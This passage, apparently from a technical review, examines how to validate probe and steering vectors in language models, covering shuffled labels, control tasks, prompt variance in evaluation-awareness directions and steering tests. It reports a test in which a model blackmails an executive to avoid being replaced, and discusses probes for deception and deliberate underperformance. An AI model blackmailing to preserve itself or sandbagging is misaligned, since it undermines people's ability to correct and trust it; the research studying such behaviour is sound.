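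Suppose the similarities between emotions vary for three reasons: the emotions themselves, the particular texts and random noise. If the emotions account for a share a of the variance and the texts for a share b, then

correlation between two models with the same texts = a + b

correlation between two sets of texts in one model = a

A correlation of 0.95 between models fits a = 0.90 and b = 0.05 just as well as a = 0.05 and b = 0.90. Adding new texts can distinguish the two cases, but adding more models can't. Xing and colleagues found median correlations of 0.95 across models and 0.66 across sources. Under this simple model, the source therefore accounts for about 0.3 of the variance.

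The face photographs put disgust closer to happiness in all three models, but this agreement is misleading. The other sources more often put disgust near anger and fear near surprise. Someone who had used only those photographs could have reported an unusual relation between disgust and happiness and cited three independent models as support.

The same doubt applies to the close match between Claude and Gemma 2, because Claude wrote the stories in both studies. The replication proposes repeating the work with stories from another generator or from human writers.

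Nearly all stories about an emotion have features in common, and using new writers would not remove them. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may represent situations that people describe in emotional language. Stories about desperation usually involve people running out of options, so a "desperate" vector could just track how few options are left.

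Peiris's evidence includes an episode from the Mythos Preview system card in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" score rose while the model was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong answer hard to explain as an emotion and easier to explain as a response to having a way forward. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers they believe to be right, so the episode fits both explanations.

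A better test would use stories in which the feeling doesn't match the situation, such as one about a trapped climber who is calm and one about a rich man who is desperate despite having every option open. The rich man's story should score higher if the vector represents desperation, and the climber's should score higher if it represents a lack of options.

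## Checks that separate a disposition from an artifact

A format control or a word-vector baseline can expose a confound only if the researcher already suspects it. Other checks don't require guessing what went wrong. They range from easy tests that show only that a score beats chance to demanding ones that compare the score with the model's behaviour in situations not used to build the vector.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

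A probe with enough parameters can learn almost any labels, even meaningless ones. To measure how serious this problem is, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. A probe can get the random tags right only by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang call the random-tag task a control task, and they call the gap between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity.

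| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the network does nearly as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of the layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

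Random tags have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table would solve the control task for every word in the training data without any learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes.

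A mean-difference vector has no weights to train, so memorization is less of a worry. The equivalent check is to shuffle the labels and rebuild the vector. With contrastive pairs, that means swapping the two sides of each pair at random:

shuffled **v** = average of sᵢ(**p**ᵢ − **n**ᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

Suppose a warmth vector has an AUROC of 0.80 on new texts, while 200 vectors built from shuffled labels average 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The real vector scores six standard deviations above the shuffled average, so luck can't explain its success, but a confound still can. If the warm replies were also longer, shuffling would break the labels' link to length as well as to warmth, and a vector that measured only length would pass just as easily. If the vector fails, the texts may be too few or too noisy to reveal a trait that the model does represent.

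Very clean data can also fail this check. If every pair differed by the same vector, each shuffled average would be a shorter copy of that vector, perhaps reversed. A measure that ignores the sign would then give the real and shuffled vectors the same score.

A random direction provides another baseline, and its AUROC can be well above 0.5. Noël examined the 400 prompts that Nguyen and colleagues had used to test their direction for evaluation awareness. A classifier that only counted words separated the test prompts from the deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. When two groups differ this much, almost any direction picks up some of the difference. Random directions averaged 0.599 at a single layer, after reversing any that scored below 0.5. Reporting only the best layer raises this baseline further.

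### How much of a score belongs to the model

Even when a direction beats chance, its score may depend more on the researcher's prompts than on the model. Noël's August 2026 paper, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, uses generalizability theory to estimate how much each contributes.

Suppose a researcher scores two models with two prompts and gets one of these results:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
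|---|---|---|
| First result: model A | 60 | 70 |
| First result: model B | 64 | 74 |
| Second result: model A | 60 | 74 |
| Second result: model B | 64 | 70 |

In the first result, the second prompt adds 10 points for both models, and B beats A by 4 with either prompt. In the theory, these are a prompt effect and a model effect. In the second result, the prompt effect is still 10 points on average, but there is no model effect because both models average 67. There is instead an interaction between model and prompt, since A does better with one prompt and B with the other. A researcher who used only one prompt would report a 4-point difference between the models in both cases, but in the second case the choice of prompt would determine which model scored higher.

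The generalizability coefficient measures how well scores rank the models:

Eρ² = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × prompt)/k + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(residual)/(kn)]

Here σ² is the variance from each source, k is the number of prompts and n is the number of sets of test items. A coefficient of 1 means perfectly reliable rankings, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. The prompt effect is missing from the formula because it raises or lowers all the models' scores together.

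Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation, including a trial watched by an oversight team, and six of ordinary use, including a private chat and an agent halfway through a job. Pairing every evaluation description with every ordinary one gave 36 prompt pairs, each wrapped around the same task text. Noël built a direction from each pair in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A model's score was the distance between 0.5 and the AUROC of its best layer.

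Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in these scores, and the coefficient for a study with one prompt pair was 0.018. With one prompt pair and unlimited test items, the last two terms of the formula go to zero, but the coefficient rises only to 0.021, which implies an interaction variance about 47 times the model variance. The coefficient would rise to 0.541 with unlimited prompts and the same number of items.

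As in the earlier case, the sign of the correlation between score and model size depended on the prompts. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 prompt pairs and negative for 15, and it ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. These trends were reproducible effects of the prompts, even though correlations across four models are usually little more than noise. When Noël split the test items in half, the two halves gave similar slopes for the same prompt pair (a reliability of 0.874).

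Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fitted the published description but differed in details that papers rarely report, such as which layers they used and whether they included blank tokens in the average. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

Even a good instrument can have a low coefficient if the things it measures barely differ, like a thermometer in a house where every room is at 20 °C. The four Qwen2.5 models may not differ much in evaluation awareness, and four models are too few to estimate the model variance well. The models' share was larger in two other families, at 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, but the coefficients were still only 0.067 and 0.263. Noël's score measures how well a direction separates two groups of prompts, so the 0.8% doesn't apply to trait scores such as warmth. The method can still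 be used for those scores, and it supports using many prompts. Noël estimates that about nine would be enough if models differ as much as published scores imply.

The paper also reanalyses two published studies that disagree about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that it rises with size across 15 models. Manek (2026) found the opposite trend across 11 models, and also reported that the depth of the best layer changes with size.

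| Published result | Noël's check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues: score correlates with size at 0.600 | Subtract what choosing the best layer gains by chance | Correlation of 0.561, so the result survives |
| Manek: depth of the best layer changes with size | Resample the test items | Best layer moves across 26% of the model at the median and up to 83%, so its depth is too uncertain to show a trend |
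| Manek: Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.190 | Shuffle the pairs | Shuffled directions average 0.203 or 0.220, so the score is no better than chance |

For four of Manek's models, the shuffled directions reached 70–116% of the published scores. Each model had two values because the released code contained two ways of presenting the prompt. One model clearly scored above its shuffled directions with the first presentation, and two others did with the second. The shuffling seems fair here because the pairs were far from identical. The direction from a single pair had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. The other study's result survived, but it is less secure than it looks because Noël could not run the shuffled-pair check on those 15 models.

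### Swapping the reference

Researchers can treat the reference in the same way as the prompt. Instead of defending one choice, they can try several and report which findings hold for all of them:

1. Before computing any scores, write down the claim, such as "A is warmer than B", and list the references that could reasonably support it.
2. For each reference, rebuild the trait vector, the zero point and the unit. Keep the trait texts, the layer and the tokens the same.
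3. Score the same new texts with every version.
4. Repeat the procedure with fresh texts for each reference, to see how much the scores move when the kind of reference stays the same.
5. Report every version's ranking and signs, and the range of each difference.

Suppose three chatbots share a base model, so their activations have the same coordinates, here warmth and chattiness. Replies written to be warm average (3, 0). A researcher considers three references: replies written to be cold, at (−3, 0), with the score's zero at the midpoint between warm and cold; the average of many characters, at (1, 0); and encyclopedia text, at (0, −4). The trait vector, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0) with either of the first two references and (0.6, 0.8) with the encyclopedia text. Each chatbot's replies have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the scores are in standard deviations.

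| Chatbot | Average default reply | Cold replies | Many characters | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | +2 | +1 | +3.6 |
| B | (0.5, 2) | +0.5 | −0.5 | +5.1 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 | +2.6 |

The researcher can now check each claim:

| Claim | Cold replies | Many characters | Encyclopedia | Holds throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is warmer than C | by 3 | by 3 | by 1 | yes |
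| A is warmer than B | by 1.5 | by 1.5 | no, colder by 1.5 | no |
| A scores above zero | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B scores above zero | yes | no | yes | no |

The two failures have different causes. B's sign changes between the first two references because only the zero point moved, so the researcher should report differences between scores instead of calling B warm or cold. A new zero can't reverse the order of A and B, so that reversal must come from the direction, along which chattier text now scores higher. The researcher might reasonably drop the encyclopedia as a poor match for chat, but should have decided that before seeing the scores, or should at least report that dropping it changed the result.

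A claim that passes still depends on which references were used. For example, A scores above zero against all three, but it would score −1 if the average warm reply were set as zero. References can also agree because they share a flaw. If the warm replies were longer than the texts in every reference, longer texts would score higher whichever reference was used.

### Steering as a test of the direction

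Unlike these checks, steering can show that the model uses the direction. Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They described 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose between the activities in every pair, presented in both orders, and the researchers converted its 4,032 choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They also scored the words describing each activity on each emotion vector. Across the activities, "blissful" scores correlated with Elo ratings at 0.71 and "hostile" scores at −0.74.

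They then steered the model with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, applying each to the words of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with a rival would be preferred about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, and about 15% of the time after losing 303. Vectors that had correlated more strongly with preference beforehand also shifted preference more in the same direction when used for steering (r = 0.85 across the 35 vectors).

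General disruption of the model can't easily explain steering effects that run in opposite directions and match earlier correlations. It is harder to rule out that steering on the words for an activity may make the activity itself seem more pleasant, much as adding "delightful" to its description would, without changing what the model prefers.

The same vectors also changed behaviour unrelated to rating activities. In one test, an AI assistant reads emails revealing that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it to 0%. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain the results.

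However well steering works, it can't identify the right zero point. If **u** has length 1, adding α**u** to an activation **h** changes its score by

**u** · (**h** + α**u** − **m**) − **u** · (**h** − **m**) = α

The reference mean **m** cancels. In the original warmth example, one unit of steering raises the default answers' three scores from +1, +2 and −1 to +2, +3 and 0, but the model writes the same reply whichever zero the researcher chooses. To tie the zero to behaviour, a researcher could steer in small steps from cold to warm and find the point where readers judge the replies to be neither. That zero would depend on the readers and the questions, but it would correspond to something people can observe.

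A failed steering test can also mislead. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen model on 50 tasks in which it could use tools or ask the user for help. Adding an "autonomy" vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its replies increased the number of actions it took on its own from 0.3 to 2.1 per task. Adding it only while the model wrote its replies had no detectable effect. Someone who had tried only the second method might have concluded that the direction was irrelevant.

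### When different vectors do the same thing

A probe may fit its labels well without providing a vector that steers the model well. In Yap's study, the probes for eagerness to use tools and for willingness to take risks fitted their labels almost equally well (R² of 0.792 and 0.795). Steering with the tool vector increased tool use, but steering with the risk vector made the model ask fewer questions without making it take more actions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the distance between positive and negative examples in activation space explained 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked.

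Steering with a vector may also change more than the vector's label suggests. All five of Yap's vectors mainly affected whether the model acted alone or consulted the user, and the deference vector even made the model ask the user less often. By contrast, *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering toward "nervous" raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the score for carelessness, a correlated trait, by only 15.4. Measuring several traits after steering along one of them is a simple way to distinguish these cases.

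Vectors that are almost at right angles can have similar effects. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tried to use vectors to make two models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. One vector came from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The others came from the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, with no data about sycophancy. The absolute cosine between each role vector and the sycophancy vector was below 0.17. Yet the role vectors achieved, on average, 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

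The small overlap between the vectors can't explain the result in Gemma, because steering toward the roles moved activations, if anything, slightly toward sycophancy along the original vector. The figure for Qwen is weaker evidence, since random vectors of the same strength also made Qwen less sycophantic. Their effects varied so much that the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. But in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), four random directions left the emotions in a speech model's output virtually unchanged.

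Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a general reason why different vectors can have the same effect. If later layers ignore some direction, anyone can add that direction to a steering vector without changing the output. Suppose a model's output depends only on the first of two numbers. Steering with (1, 0) and with (1, 5) then has the same effect, although the vectors have a cosine of only 0.20. Used for scoring, they disagree badly:

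| Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 17 |
| (3, −1) | 3 | −2 |

The two vectors rank the activations in opposite orders. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the right one for measuring the trait.

The mathematics is sound, but Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are weaker evidence that real models ignore most directions. They compared mean-difference vectors with vectors from PCA, and classifiers found little difference between the resulting texts even when the cosine between the vectors was as low as −0.54. The texts may have been similar because neither vector had much effect at that strength.

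They also added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. The model did respond to these, as its raw next-token scores moved 54–105% as far as they did with the steering vector. In Qwen, adding a random vector had about 0.7 times the effect of replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing a vector with another of equal length at right angles moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, if the model responded equally to every direction.

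Researchers have also tried to separate traits by making their vectors exactly perpendicular. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found that this hardly changed behaviour, while *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that it substantially weakened steering. The amount of original overlap may explain the difference. In the first study, the vectors for the five main personality traits were already nearly perpendicular. In the second, extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, so removing openness from the extraversion vector would turn it by about 43 degrees.

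### Predicting behaviour on new tasks

Steering shows what happens when a researcher changes the score, but a measure of disposition should also predict behaviour when nobody intervenes. A simple correlation can be a misleading test of this. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied a direction that separates money already won or lost from gains and losses that exist only on paper. Across all the prompts, a one-standard-deviation increase in projection was associated with an 84 Swiss franc increase in the wager. Controlling for the amount at stake, the subject and other features of the prompts reduced the difference to 5 francs, which was no longer significant. Within matched pairs of prompts, the change in projection barely correlated with the change in wager (r = 0.072) or in willingness to take risks (r = 0.001).

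The result of a check also depends on how behaviour is measured. Sun and Zhang built a vector for forgiveness and used it to steer Qwen 2.5-7B in games where another player had wronged the model. With stronger steering, a judge model rated the replies as more forgiving, but in several of the games Qwen's choices became less forgiving. The vector would therefore have passed a check that used only the judge's ratings. For example, when asked how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it, the strongly steered model talked about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30.

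Activations can nevertheless predict some behaviour that descriptions miss. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tested whether training a model on one value would also strengthen others. Similarities between written descriptions of the values barely predicted this (rank correlation 0.05). Similarities between activations recorded while the model applied the values predicted it significantly better. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* had less success with activations from neutral prompts. The trained models' behaviour fell into six groups of related traits, but only the empathy group reappeared in their activations more clearly than expected by chance. The two studies' results may differ because neutral prompts give a model little occasion to be cruel or reckless.

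A vector should also work on new kinds of task, without adjustment. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. The table compares it with probes trained on each new dataset:

| New dataset | AUROC, role-play probe | AUROC, probe trained on the new dataset |
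|---|---|---|
| Admitting insider trading when questioned | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

As with the lie probes that Moustafa and colleagues tested, the information was there, but the role-play probe often relied on the wrong part of it. The probe's low score on underperformance therefore doesn't mean the model was being honest.

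To test convincingly whether some models are warmer than others, researchers would need to fix the vector, layer, reference and prediction in advance. They would score each model on ordinary requests, then have people who don't know the scores rate its behaviour in quite different situations, such as replying to someone who has just lost a job. They would need plenty of models, because with only ten, a correlation of 0.6 between score and behaviour has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 25, the number Taubenfeld and colleagues tested on everyday dilemmas, the interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.80.
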